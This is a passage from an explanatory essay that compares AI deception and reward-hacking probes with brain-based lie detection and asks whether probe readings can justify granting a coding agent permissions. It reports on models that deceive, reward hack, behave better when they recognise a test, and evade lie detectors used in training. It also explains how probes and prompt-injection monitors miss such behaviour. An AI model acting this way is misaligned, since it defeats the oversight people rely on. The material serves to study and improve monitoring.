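The researchers then combined a direction that shifted the models' choices in games with one that shifted their answers to questionnaires. Choices and answers shifted together in 91% of cases. When the researchers reversed the questionnaire direction, choices and answers shifted opposite ways in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. So a model could claim to be more cautious while taking more risks.

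This raises a concern about deception probes, because the standard probe is built from a pair of instructions, to be honest or to be deceptive, that work much like a description of a risk-taker. If deception works as risk-taking does, such a probe may track how the model presents itself rather than what it is about to do. Kocielnik and colleagues studied only risk, in single decisions rather than long agent tasks, so this is a possibility for developers to test. Their results also suggest that more than one internal direction can influence behaviour. Directions derived from instructions and from the model's own choices both changed how it played the games, and each kept about 92% of its effect after the researchers removed what it shared with the other. A probe that reads only one of these directions could miss behaviour driven by the other.

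### Probes for tool use

Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, built two probes to predict an agent's tool use, which the coding company cares about. One predicts at each step whether the task needs a tool, and the other predicts whether the next tool action is of low, medium or high risk. Both read sparse autoencoder features just before the agent acts. On recorded tasks, the tool-need probe was right 75% of the time for GPT-OSS 20B and 71% for Gemma 3 27B.

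The risk probe's accuracy on GPT-OSS was 90%, but 89% of the actions were low-risk, so labelling every action "low" would have been nearly as accurate. The probe flagged 49 of the 69 high-risk actions. A company that let the agent proceed whenever the probe did not flag an action would have let through the other 20.

To test which features mattered, Tatsat and Shater set some of them to zero. For GPT-OSS, zeroing the top ten reversed the tool-need probe's prediction on four of ten steps. But they changed only the copy of the features that went into the probe. The model never received the altered activations, so its choice of tool couldn't have changed. The test shows that the monitor depends on those features. Tatsat and Shater acknowledge this and leave the effect on the model's actions to future work.

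Their other figures hint at what such work might find. In a replay, GPT-OSS failed to call a tool on 34% of the steps that needed one, and the probe detected a need on about 75% of those failures. On the test set, the probe had detected a need on 74% of all steps that required a tool. It therefore seems to detect a need about as often when the model skips the tool as when it uses it. That makes the probe useful for catching omissions but a poor predictor of what the model will do. This is unsurprising, because the training labels recorded the correct next action rather than the model's own.

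### Lesions, stimulation and exact reruns

The ability to intervene on models is a great advantage over brain scanning, as optimists say, but neuroscientists also have lesions and stimulation. Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, point out that doctors have used brain damage for well over a century to find out which areas language needs. The location of the damage now accounts for more than 60% of the variation in the severity of long-term language loss after a stroke. Electrical stimulation can test whether activating an area produces a behavior. In animals, stimulating either of the two areas that control eye movements triggers those movements.

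Fridriksson and his co-authors used stroke patients as a standard for evaluating AI. They disrupted layers of a 13-billion-parameter model, gave it the same tests as the patients, and used its errors to predict where a person making the same errors would have brain damage. In about two thirds of the conditions, the prediction matched the damage in patients with similar errors better than chance. They don't claim that the model and the brain work in the same way.

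A developer has control over the comparison that a neurologist lacks. A stroke destroys whatever tissue the blocked artery supplied, and usually nobody tested the patient beforehand. A developer can change one direction and rerun the same input, so that the two runs differ only in that change. They can also delete a thousand random directions to find out how much damage any deletion does, then restore the model exactly. No one can give patients random lesions for comparison or return a brain to the same starting state.

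It is therefore much easier to establish in a model than in a brain whether a signal affects behaviour on a given input. Developers still have to infer what role the signal plays, and their only advantage there is that experiments are easy to run. The coding company can remove its probe's direction, rerun the planted test failures, and find out how many of the agent's false reports depend on that direction. It can't do this for a kind of lie it has never got the agent to tell, because it has no run to repeat.

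## Whether a reading from tests holds in deployment

Suppose the company plants hundreds of failing tests and its probe flags 95% of the false reports that follow. That figure comes from short coding tasks with a planted failure, run on one version of the model. Once the agent has its new permissions, it will take on other tasks, read much longer files, call more tools and eventually run on updated weights. Any of these changes can shift the model's activations, while the probe's weights and threshold stay the same.

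The company will notice if the probe's scores for honest work drift upwards, because false alarms will pile up. But if its scores for lies drift downwards, the probe will stop flagging them, and nobody will have a reason to check.

### New kinds of lies

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-playing lies told by a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, then tested it on three other datasets without retraining it. Its AUROC was 0.874 on a simulated stock trader's denials of using inside information when asked directly, 0.706 on the trader's reports to its manager, and 0.606 on deliberate underperformance.

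Probes trained on each new dataset reached between 0.869 and 0.950, so the activations contained the information that the role-play probe did not pick up. That probe had learned a direction that worked for role-play and little else.

To find a better direction, Yoo and Skapars split the role-play activations into principal components, which are directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them. They searched the top 100 for a subset that carried over and found that about 8 to 15 were enough. A probe restricted to these components, with its weights fitted only to role-play, reached 0.929 on the trader's reports and 0.832 on underperformance. But the search used labelled examples from the new dataset to choose the components, so the company couldn't run it for a kind of lie it has never seen.

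Without such examples, the useful components are hard to identify. The components that the original probe weighted most heavily generalised no better than the full probe. Yoo and Skapars therefore had a language model describe each component, based on the role-play examples that scored highest and lowest on it, and rate how well it was likely to generalise. Using the 19 components with the highest ratings raised the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881 on the trader's reports, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on underperformance. These results, from one model and one training set, suggest that a developer can sometimes repair a probe in advance, though the repair worked worst on the dataset that differed most from the training data.

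A probe can also do worse than guessing. In a retrospective on a contest between lie detectors, the research group EleutherAI found that all five linear probes it tested gave significantly inverted readings on at least one unfamiliar dataset. Lies on those datasets tended to score lower than honest answers, so a low score could be evidence of a lie.

### Longer inputs

The most detailed account of a probe in commercial use is Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). It describes probes that read Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations to flag users' requests for help with cyberattacks. Examples are easier to label for this task than for detecting deception, because security experts can judge a request by reading it.

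The team trained most of its probes on short prompts and tested them on other kinds, including prompts of up to about a million tokens that placed the request among whole code repositories. The table shows the share of attacks missed by a linear probe that averages over all tokens, by the probe the team selected, and by Gemini 2.5 Flash when asked to classify the prompt.

| Type of attack | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
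|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Very long prompt | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversation that turns malicious | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known methods of bypassing safeguards | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Requests rewritten to disguise the attack | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The linear probe fails on long prompts because it averages its scores over all the tokens. Suppose each attack token scores +5, each ordinary token scores −1, and the alarm goes off when the average is above 0. A prompt with 100 tokens of each kind averages +2. If the same 100 attack tokens are in a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. With the false alarm rates that the team measured on ordinary traffic, the absence of an alarm has a Bayes factor of 0.14 for short prompts and 0.996 for long ones. The same probe therefore gives fairly good evidence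 that a short prompt is harmless, but almost none for a long prompt.

Using only the highest-scoring tokens causes false alarms instead, since a million tokens offer many chances for a high score. One such probe caught every long attack but flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. The team chose a probe that takes weighted averages over stretches of ten tokens and uses the highest average, which cut false alarms on long prompts to 1.2%. They chose it after comparing designs on the test data, so its results may be slightly overstated. Another probe, trained on long prompts, missed only 1.3% of the long attacks, but training it cost 22 times as much.

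So the developer could fix the problem with long prompts after finding it. Disguised attacks were a much harder problem, and training a probe on a type of attack did not ensure that it would catch that type. The training data included conversations that turn malicious, yet the selected probe missed a quarter of those in the test. No probe was best on every kind of prompt. Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the probes now running in Gemini. For these probes, they recommend passing uncertain cases to a language model. In their tests, passing on about 8% of prompts led to fewer errors than using the probe or the language model alone, although the error bars were wide.

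### Tools and long runs

An agent's transcript mixes the model's own words with logs, files and web pages, and any of these can affect a probe. One risk is prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material the agent will read. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) tested a detector that monitors parts of a model's attention layers. Its developers had chosen those parts using simple artificial examples. The detector's average AUROC was 0.97 on a dataset of single exchanges and 0.57 on a version of AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents using tools. An improved method trained on the same artificial examples scored only 0.05 higher there.

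*AgentDecept* (2026) had better results with agents under pressure to deceive. It ran transcripts of Gemini agents through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and applied probes to its activations. The probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979. It detected 56.8% of the runs with falsification at a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% at a threshold that flagged 1%. Because the activations came from GLM rather than Gemini, the probes could not detect anything that Gemini had left out of the transcripts.

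The false alarm rate here is per turn, so false alarms add up when a company leaves its agent working all weekend. At a rate of 2% per turn, an honest run of 50 turns has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, if false alarms are independent. To keep the chance for the whole run at 2%, the company would have to set the threshold so that it flags only 0.04% of honest turns. The probe already misses four fifths of the falsified runs at 1%, and it would miss more at the stricter threshold. Keeping false alarms rare on longer runs therefore makes the absence of a flag weaker evidence that a run was honest.

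In November 2026, FAR.AI released *SynthDeception*, a dataset of realistic agent scenarios from several domains. FAR.AI uses it to test transfer in two ways. It trains probes on the new scenarios and measures how well they detect deception and sabotage, and it runs the probes from *Telling FIBS* on the scenarios with models of increasing size. On two sabotage benchmarks, those older probes had already beaten leading language models that could see only an agent's actions. Success on SynthDeception would be evidence that a probe works in unfamiliar domains, but it couldn't establish how well the probe works on a company's real tasks, because people or models invented every scenario.

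Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) studies reward hacking, another failure a coding company would care about. A model reward hacks when it gets a good score without doing what the task was meant to achieve, for example by copying a remembered solution after being told to solve the problem independently. Across three open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) and three agent benchmarks, Goodfire found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs. The researchers subtracted average activations on simple artificial code examples to get a direction that accompanies hacking, and built probes to detect it. They report that the probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch hacks that language models miss when reading the agent's written reasoning.

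If that holds up, the transfer from toy code to long agent runs is more impressive than most. But Goodfire sells interpretability tools and has a commercial interest in the result. It argues that the signal represents cheating partly because internet passages about gaming a speed test or hiding information strongly activate it. Labels based on such passages can be wrong, as with the coffee feature that also responded to coffins.

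Hacking is also more common in the benchmarks than in ordinary work. If half of all runs involve hacking, an alarm with a Bayes factor of 20 raises the probability of hacking to 95%. If only 1% of a company's real tasks involve hacking, the same alarm raises it to only 17%. In this respect, a reading that raises no alarm is more reassuring in deployment, but only because hacking was unlikely to begin with.

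### New people, new scanners and new weights

Neuroscientists have long had to make decoders work on brains they weren't trained on. Brains differ in shape, so researchers usually warp each scan to fit a common template, but the fine pattern of activity still varies from person to person. Scanners also differ, for instance in magnet strength. The decoder that Varoquaux and colleagues built worked better on new people than on new studies, which suggests that differences between experiments can matter more than differences between brains.

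Copies of an AI model have identical weights, so a probe fitted to one copy fits them all, without the alignment needed to compare different people's brains. This is a large advantage, but it lasts only until the developer trains the model further, because the updated model is more like a new person with a similar brain.

For example, suppose that lies in the old model average 2 along the probe's direction, honest answers average 0, and the alarm goes off at 1.5. Further training then turns the signal for lying 60 degrees away from that direction without weakening it. Lies now average 2 × cos 60° = 1 on the probe, and a typical lie no longer sets off the alarm. A change like this could explain why the Did-You-Lie probe did worse on secrets instilled by training than on one given in a prompt.

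A developer can refit the probe by running the old labelled transcripts through the new model, which is far easier than scanning a new person for hours. But the old model wrote those transcripts, so the refitted probe will detect how the new model processes the old model's lies, and the new model may lie differently.

### Models that recognise a test

AI models sometimes detect that they are being tested, just as people in a brain scanner always know that they are in an experiment. A model's internal recognition of a test, called evaluation awareness, can make it behave differently than it would in real use.

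Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, behaved well in Anthropic's tests, but misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases when researchers steered its internal states to suppress its recognition that it was being tested. This is good evidence that the model behaved well partly because it recognised the tests. Steering can disturb a model in other ways, so 8% isn't an estimate of how often it would misbehave in deployment.

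Suppose a model misbehaves in 8% of the situations it takes to be real, never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and recognises 95% of tests. It will misbehave in 0.4% of tests, so testers who run 100 have a 67% chance of seeing no misbehaviour.

*AutoHoney*, from Google DeepMind, gave models conflicting goals, then tested them with opportunities for covert misbehaviour placed in four real codebases. Models that recognised the test usually behaved better, but some still misbehaved.

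A model's awareness of being tested can also distort a probe's training. If the examples of deception come from contrived scenarios and the honest ones from ordinary traffic, the probe may learn to detect when the model recognises a test. Goodfire's description of reward hacking includes models recognising that they are in an evaluation, so its probes may respond partly to that recognition. They would then respond less strongly when a model cheats on a real task.

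### Unspoken awareness in Claude Opus 4.6

Developers used to find evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, mainly when the model mentioned it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into English, to look for cases where it didn't. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer was going to have it replaced and was having an affair. The model didn't blackmail him, and its written reasoning didn't mention suspecting a test. But the autoencoder described its activations with the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

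Nobody can check directly what the model believed, so the researchers changed things that should make it more or less suspicious that it was being tested, and checked whether the readings changed accordingly. They took 50 random tokens from each transcript's responses and counted the transcript as aware if the description of any token referred to a test. A language model graded the descriptions and agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of a sample of 186.

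The researchers first compared tests with real use. The tool found awareness of being tested in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned it. The tool flagged only 2 of 50 transcripts of Anthropic's internal coding work, both conversations about designing evaluations. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a blog post about the research, gives rates of 26% on a set of coding problems called SWE-bench Verified and under 1% on ordinary chats.

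Next, the researchers steered the model using the difference between its activations on a prompt saying it was being tested and on a matched prompt. They added this direction to the model's activations or subtracted it from them. On all six evaluations they tried, measured awareness rose when they added the direction and fell when they subtracted it. This is the weaker check, because the steering puts the signal into the activations that the tool then translates.

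The third check changed the prompts rather than the activations. The researchers had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real requests. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone trying to identify a compound made in the lab. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several differences were small enough to be noise.

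Together, these checks make it likely that the tool was detecting something close to evaluation awareness, but they don't show that its figures are accurate rates. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, checking 50 descriptions per transcript would wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts. The tool also missed cases. On the blackmail test, it found less awareness than the model openly expressed, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response several thousand tokens long. Even the descriptions of tokens next to an open mention of the test didn't refer to the test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the readings only to compare one evaluation or condition with another.

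The tool's descriptions can also include false details. One might correctly identify a text as being about Korean historical records but name a source that the text doesn't contain. The researchers found that broad themes are more reliable than details, especially themes that recur across tokens, and they looked for evidence outside the activations where they could. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the tool's output suggested that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker. The researchers then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

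What a description leaves out may matter more for permissions. In the versions the researchers evaluated, activations rebuilt from the descriptions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals, so some information was lost. What the tool finds can also depend on which layer it reads. The team examined a model deliberately trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers. A version of the tool that read a layer just before the model's midpoint produced descriptions that mentioned those flaws. A version that read a layer two thirds of the way through mentioned individual habits that came from the flaws, but not the flaws themselves.

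A developer who wants to rely on a safety test needs to know that the model did not recognise it as a test. This requires a negative reading from an awareness detector, but the detector could miss awareness, just as a deception probe could miss deception.

### Training against a detector

A developer who finds deception with a probe will want to train it away, and could use the probe's readings to do so. This training can make the model more honest, or it can make the probe less informative while the model still deceives.

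Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested this at FAR.AI in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, using a lie detector to help label responses during training. Their dataset had 65,000 examples, each with a truthful and a deceptive response. FAR.AI's summary, *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), lists the conditions under which deception fell: a detector with a high true positive rate, training on existing responses rather than the model's own new ones, and a strong penalty for moving far from the original model. Models trained with good detectors were overwhelmingly honest, but more than 80% of responses were deceptive when the detectors were poor (Cundy, 2025, *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors*).

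The probe's miss rate strongly affects how much a passing result can be trusted. Suppose a company retrains a deceptive model until it passes a probe for deception, and each attempt has a 10% chance of making the model honest and otherwise leaves it deceptive. If the probe misses a third of deceptive models and has no false alarms, each attempt has a 10% chance of producing an honest model that passes and a 30% chance of producing a deceptive one that passes. The model the company ends up with therefore has a 75% chance of being deceptive. If the probe misses only 1% of deceptive models, the chance is about 8%. The probe doesn't get worse during retraining in either case, but the company keeps retraining until the model becomes honest or the probe misses its deception.

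Oversight with lie detectors may work better on larger models. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, used a detector to send suspicious responses to trusted reviewers. Undetected deception fell from 34% with a 1-billion-parameter model to 14% with a 405-billion-parameter model. But the method was unreliable when the detector's training data differed from the data it was used on, the same weakness that Yoo and Skapars found in their role-play probe.

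A developer can keep one detector out of training and use it only for testing, which protects it from direct training pressure. But if the developer keeps using its readings to choose between versions of the model, the choice will favour both honest versions and dishonest ones that the detector misses, as in the retraining example.

Developers change their models all the time, and may use readings of their internal states to decide how. Brain scanning has no close equivalent. People can learn to change their own brain signals through neurofeedback, and some can interfere with a lie detection experiment, but neuroscientists don't normally reshape a person's brain until the decoder gives the answer they want. A brain decoder can fail on a new person or in a new scanner, but its earlier readings usually haven't shaped the brain it is reading.

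## Whether a reading can justify a permission

Courts have had to decide whether a brain reading is good enough to act on, and researchers have tested whether brain scans can predict which released prisoners will be arrested again. The coding company faces a similar choice about its agent, and the human cases are a useful starting point because people have debated them in detail.

### A lie detector in court

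Lorne Semrau, a clinical psychologist, owned two companies that provided psychiatric care in nursing homes in Tennessee and Mississippi. Prosecutors accused him of billing for more expensive services than his psychiatrists had recorded. Semrau said he had chosen the billing codes in good faith. He wanted Steven Laken, the head of a company that sold fMRI lie detection, to tell the jury that brain scans supported this claim. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Tennessee heard Laken and two government experts over two days in May 2010, then excluded the evidence. An appeals court agreed, for reasons Judge Jane Stranch gave in *United States v. Lorne Semrau* (2012). No American court had ruled on such evidence in a criminal case before.

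Laken had scanned Semrau twice on one day in December 2009. The first scan, with questions such as whether he had used a billing code "to cheat or defraud Medicare", came out as "not deceptive". The second, about a separate set of charges, came out as "being deceptive". Laken attributed this to tiredness, shortened the questions and scanned Semrau again two weeks later, and the result was "not deceptive".

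The court's main objection was that nobody knew the test's error rate outside the laboratory. Laken reported accuracies of 86% to 97%, although a study designed to be more realistic found 71%. His participants had typically "stolen" a ring or a watch as part of the experiment and could earn a little money by fooling the scanner. Semrau was facing prison over decisions he made years earlier, and he was 63, while nobody in Laken's studies was over 50. Stranch doubted that researchers could ever measure the real error rate, because only Semrau knew whether he was lying. Researchers who test probes on models with hidden goals have the same difficulty.

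The third scan made matters worse. Laken distrusted the second result because, he testified, his method had "a huge false positive problem" and flagged truthful people as lying 60% to 70% of the time. But that reason would justify retesting anyone until they passed. Suppose the test flags 65% of truthful people and 90% of liars, and its errors are independent. A pass on a single scan then has a Bayes factor of 0.29 for lying. If people can take up to ten scans and stop when they pass, 99% of truthful people and 65% of liars will get a pass, and the factor rises to 0.66, which makes a pass weaker evidence of truthfulness.

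Laken's report also contained an error of reverse inference. In one study, the test had recognised only 6% of truthful people as truthful. Laken concluded that a "deceptive" result for someone who claims to be truthful is right only 6% of the time. Peter Imrey, a statistician who testified for the government, said this doesn't follow. If half of the people tested are lying, and the test flags all of them along with 94% of the truthful ones, there is a 52% chance that someone it flags is lying.

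Two of the court's other reasons would apply even to an accurate test. First, Laken could say only that Semrau had been truthful overall, and he conceded that Semrau might have lied on some of the important questions, but the jury had to judge dozens of separate charges. It convicted Semrau on three counts and acquitted him on nearly all the others, which is compatible with his having been "generally truthful". Second, the prosecutors didn't know about the scans beforehand, so Semrau's lawyer could have kept a bad result private, and Semrau risked nothing by being tested. A developer that runs its own probes and chooses which results to publish has the same advantage.

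Moriarty (2026) reports in *Off-Label Neuroimaging* that courts have continued to reject fMRI lie detection. She proposes that judges admit non-medical brain evidence only if researchers have tested it in the real world. She considers the usual criteria, such as peer review and a known error rate, too lax because small, unreplicated studies can meet them. For example, she notes that courts often accept diffusion tensor imaging, which maps the brain's wiring, as proof of head injuries, though doctors don't yet use it to diagnose them. In one case, an expert estimated that he misinterpreted 1% to 2% of scans, and the court treated this as 98% certainty that his opinion was free of error.

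According to the 2024 opinion article on mental state decoders, they will probably never be fit for real-world decisions. Moriarty and Stranch are less pessimistic. Moriarty thinks fMRI may eventually tell lies from truth if large trials prove its accuracy, and Stranch wrote that there "may well come a time" when a judge admits such a test.

### Brain activity and rearrest

A decision to release a prisoner, like a permission for an AI agent, depends on future behavior, whereas Semrau's scans concerned what he had already done. For *Neuroprediction of future rearrest* (2013), Aharoni, Vincent and colleagues scanned 96 men in two New Mexico prisons before their release. The men had to press a button when they saw the letter X, which appeared 84% of the time, but not when they saw a K. The frequent Xs made pressing a habit, and on average the men wrongly pressed for a quarter of the Ks. The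 researchers measured how strongly each man's anterior cingulate responded to these mistakes. They expected the response to reflect control over impulses, though Lieberman and Eisenberger later called the same region selective for pain.

They then followed the men for an average of almost three years. Those with low activity had about twice the odds of rearrest, after the researchers allowed for age, psychopathy scores, drug and alcohol problems and the number of mistakes on the task. Activity in a control region had no such association.

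That sounds like a lot, but it separates the men poorly. Poldrack (2013), in *How well can we predict future criminal acts from fMRI data?*, gives the rearrest rates for the two halves of the group as 60% and 46%. With 48 men in each half, those rates correspond to roughly these numbers:

| | Rearrested | Not rearrested |
|---|---|---|
| Low activity | 29 | 19 |
| High activity | 22 | 26 |

A board that released only the men with high activity would free 22 who were going to be rearrested and hold 19 who were not. Low activity has a Bayes factor of about 1.3 for rearrest, and high activity about 0.75. Even activity in Broca's area, with a Bayes factor of 2.3, is better evidence of language than low activity is of rearrest.

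Those numbers also come from the men the researchers used to find the effect. Poldrack praised the study and the release of its data but objected that it hadn't tested predictions on anyone new. He and Jeanette Mumford repeatedly fitted the model to nine tenths of the men and used it to predict what happened to the rest. They scored the predictions by the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, so a perfect score is 0. A model that gave every man the same forecast scored 0.214. Adding brain activity improved this only to 0.207, and adding age as well brought it to 0.203. When a reader later pointed to a follow-up paper by Aharoni's team, Poldrack replied that it didn't test predictions on new data as his analysis had.

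Allen's 2021 dissertation, *The Neuroprediction of Recidivism*, which Aharoni supervised, reported a much harder test with 538 other offenders from the same long-running project. Among the men, brain activity did not significantly improve predictions of felony rearrest over four years, whether for all, non-violent or violent felonies. It showed only weak signs of an effect on violent rearrest over a longer period. Among the women, activity did help to predict non-violent rearrest, but in the opposite direction, with more activity linked to a higher risk. Including it raised the AUROC from 0.681 to 0.695. Allen, Aharoni and colleagues later published a journal article on prediction in women, *Hemodynamic activity in the limbic system predicts reoffending in women* (2022).

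By comparison, a date of birth is free and much more informative. Allen cites a US government report in which 67.6% of offenders aged 21 or under at release were rearrested within eight years, compared with 13.4% of those aged 65 or over. (These are the two ends of the age range, which makes age look better than it would if the group were split in half.)

Aharoni and colleagues did not recommend using their scans to decide who goes free. They wrote that even if other teams replicated the effect, this would not show whether it was suitable for making predictions about individuals. They doubted that brain measures alone would ever predict better than existing risk tools, but thought adding them to those tools might help. They also thought courts might accept such evidence more readily for low-stakes decisions, such as access to treatment, than for sentencing.

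### A state now and conduct later

Laken acknowledged that his scan could show only whether Semrau believed his answers at the time of the test. It couldn't show what Semrau had intended when he submitted the bills. A state is something a person or model is in at a given moment, such as misleading someone with a particular sentence. A disposition is a lasting tendency to enter that state under certain conditions. Aharoni's team was trying to measure a disposition. A deception probe detects a state, but the company with the coding agent needs to know about the agent's disposition, because a permission covers everything the agent does until someone withdraws it.

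Suppose the agent misreports its work in one task out of 200 on average. There is a 61% chance that it misreports nothing in 100 tasks, in which case even a perfect probe flags nothing. Over 1,000 tasks the chance falls below 1%. A long run of readings without a flag can therefore be evidence about a disposition, but only if the tasks include the conditions that trigger it. FAR.AI's Bird Labs model, for instance, pursued its hidden goal only with business customers. The company's agent has never been able to change the live product unsupervised, so none of the month's readings come from a task in which it could have misused that power.

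The company also has a record of what the agent did. If staff reviewed 3,000 proposed actions and found none harmful, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the agent's proposed actions are harmful, for the same kind of work under the same supervision. A reading is worth adding only if it provides information that the record doesn't.

In research on offenders, biological measures have made risk assessment slightly more accurate. *Neuroscience informed risk assessment and management in forensic mental healthcare* puts the accuracy of current tools at 65–75%. It also describes a study that achieved 68–75% accuracy, mostly from prior convictions, long-term cannabis use and a tendency to react aggressively. Adding biological measures raised this to 72–80%.

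A probe might add more for an AI agent. The agent's record covers only one month, in which people approved everything that mattered, whereas a prisoner's covers years of unsupervised life, including the offences. In FAR.AI's test, two models made the same denial and nobody could have told from the text alone which one was lying, so the probe supplied information that the transcript lacked. The company could extend the agent's record by giving it simulated access to the live product, but an agent that recognises the simulation may behave better in it than it would with real access.

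### What a quiet reading is worth

Assume, generously, that the company's probe is as good on its own agent as FAR.AI's probe was in that test, where it flagged 94% of lies and 3% of honest denials. Assume also that those rates apply to the disposition the company is worried about, so that the probe flags 94% of agents that have it and 3% of those that don't. A quiet reading then multiplies the odds that the agent has the disposition by

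(1 − 0.94) / (1 − 0.03) = 0.06 / 0.97 ≈ 0.062

An alarm multiplies the prior odds by 0.94 / 0.03, or about 31, so how confident the company should be after an alarm depends on the odds it had reason to assign beforehand.

| Probability before the reading | After a quiet reading | After an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.8% | 97% |
| 10% | 0.7% | 78% |
| 1% | 0.06% | 24% |
| 0.1% | 0.006% | 3% |

If the company starts out thinking its agent is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, a quiet reading from this probe isn't quite enough to make it 95% sure that the agent is safe. The probe catches 94% of bad cases and would need to catch 94.9%. If the company starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the agent is unsafe, the same reading is more than enough, but very little evidence would be enough, since the company was already 90% sure.

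A probe that performs at chance changes none of these probabilities. If it flags 3% of agents whether or not they have the disposition, a quiet reading has a Bayes factor of 0.97 / 0.97 = 1. On a safe agent, this probe would be quiet just as often as the good one, so the company can't tell them apart from those readings. It has to test them on agents known to have the disposition. In FAR.AI's own tests, the share of lies caught ranged from 5% to 94%, depending on the secret.

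Repeating the reading helps only if a second reading can catch what the first one missed. If errors were independent, two quiet readings would reduce a 50% probability that the agent is bad to 0.4%. But a probe tends to miss the same things every time, like the role-play probe that missed lies told at work. If half of its misses are cases it always misses, 3% of bad agents will pass every time. No number of quiet readings can then bring the Bayes factor below 0.03, or reduce a 50% probability below 2.9%. Running the probe on a thousand copies of the agent has the same limit, because the copies share their weights. A different kind of evidence, such as an audit of the agent's files, is more likely to catch what the probe always misses.

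### Setting the cost of misplaced trust

Whether a 0.7% risk is acceptable depends on what the company stands to gain and lose. If p is the probability that the agent has the bad disposition, granting the permission is worthwhile when

(1 − p) × benefit > p × loss

If the loss from misplaced trust is 1,000 times the benefit of the permission, p has to be below 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. The table gives this limit for several ratios of loss to benefit, along with the highest probability the company could start with and still get under the limit after one quiet reading. The third column uses the probe that catches 94% of bad cases. The last uses one that catches 37% with 2% false alarms, the median result for the seven organisms that FAR.AI shared with the UK's AI Security Institute. The ratios are illustrations, since nobody has measured them for a real agent.

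| Loss as a multiple of the benefit | Highest acceptable risk | Highest starting probability, 94% caught | Highest starting probability, 37% caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 62% | 13% |
| 100 | 1% | 14% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.0016% | 0.00016% |

For low stakes, such as letting the agent run the test suite on its own, a good probe could justify the permission even if the company had serious doubts. At a ratio of 1,000, the company must be more than 98% sure that the agent is safe before it looks at the probe. If it starts with a 10% chance that the agent is unsafe, a quiet reading lowers that to 0.7%, which is still about seven times too high. If it starts with a 1% chance, the same reading lowers it to 0.06%, and the permission is justified. The probe's output is the same in both cases, so whether it justifies the permission depends on the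 company's other evidence.

The company can reduce the loss, which this calculation treats as fixed, by keeping backups, limiting how much the agent may spend or making every change reversible for a week. With the weaker probe, reducing the ratio from 1,000 to 100 allows a starting probability of 1.5%, almost the same as the better probe allows at a ratio of 1,000. Reducing the loss is also more practical, because most companies know how to make a backup, while nobody yet knows how to build a probe that catches 94% of the secrets an agent might have.

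### Acting on an alarm

With the same 0.1% limit, weak evidence can be enough to justify withdrawing a permission. Suppose the agent already has access to the live product, and the company puts the risk at 0.05%. An alarm from the better probe raises it to 1.5%. The agent is still very probably safe, but the risk is 15 times the limit, so the company should suspend access while it investigates. Even a signal with a Bayes factor of 2.3, like activity in Broca's area, would push the risk over the limit, to 0.115%.

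A weak signal justifies a restriction here only because the company was already close to the limit. The reading must also provide some evidence of deception. Laken's test classified about 65% of truthful people as liars, so even if it identified every liar, a "deceptive" result would have a Bayes factor of at most about 1.5.

Needless restrictions do harm too. If the probe checks 10,000 honest tasks a month and flags 3% of them, it will stop 300. At 15 minutes each, staff will spend 75 hours reviewing them, and may begin to dismiss alarms without looking. If the company withdraws the permission for good after every alarm, it will soon have no autonomous agent and lose the benefit it wanted. A short suspension does much less harm, so an alarm can be enough evidence to suspend the agent even when it isn't enough to retire it.

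Stopping can also be dangerous. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey about robots, points out that an immediate stop may cause harm when a robot is balancing, carrying a load or in contact with a person. The safest response may be to finish one movement first. Stopping a coding agent halfway through moving a customer database could also cause harm, so before the company connects a probe to an off switch, it needs a safe way to interrupt the agent.

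Needless restriction does much more harm when it falls on people. Holding the prisoners with low brain activity would have kept 19 men locked up who were not going to be rearrested. Aharoni and colleagues listed offenders' rights, accuracy and the legal standard of proof among the issues that would have to be settled before anyone used such predictions. When the company restricts an honest agent, it mainly loses time and money, so acting on a weak alarm is easier to defend.

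### How developers decide now

AI developers don't yet base decisions of this kind on internal readings alone. Anthropic mostly uses readings to check other evidence. For example, signs of evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 gave the company a reason to be more cautious about reassuring test results. Developers describe such tests in system cards, the documents they publish with new models.

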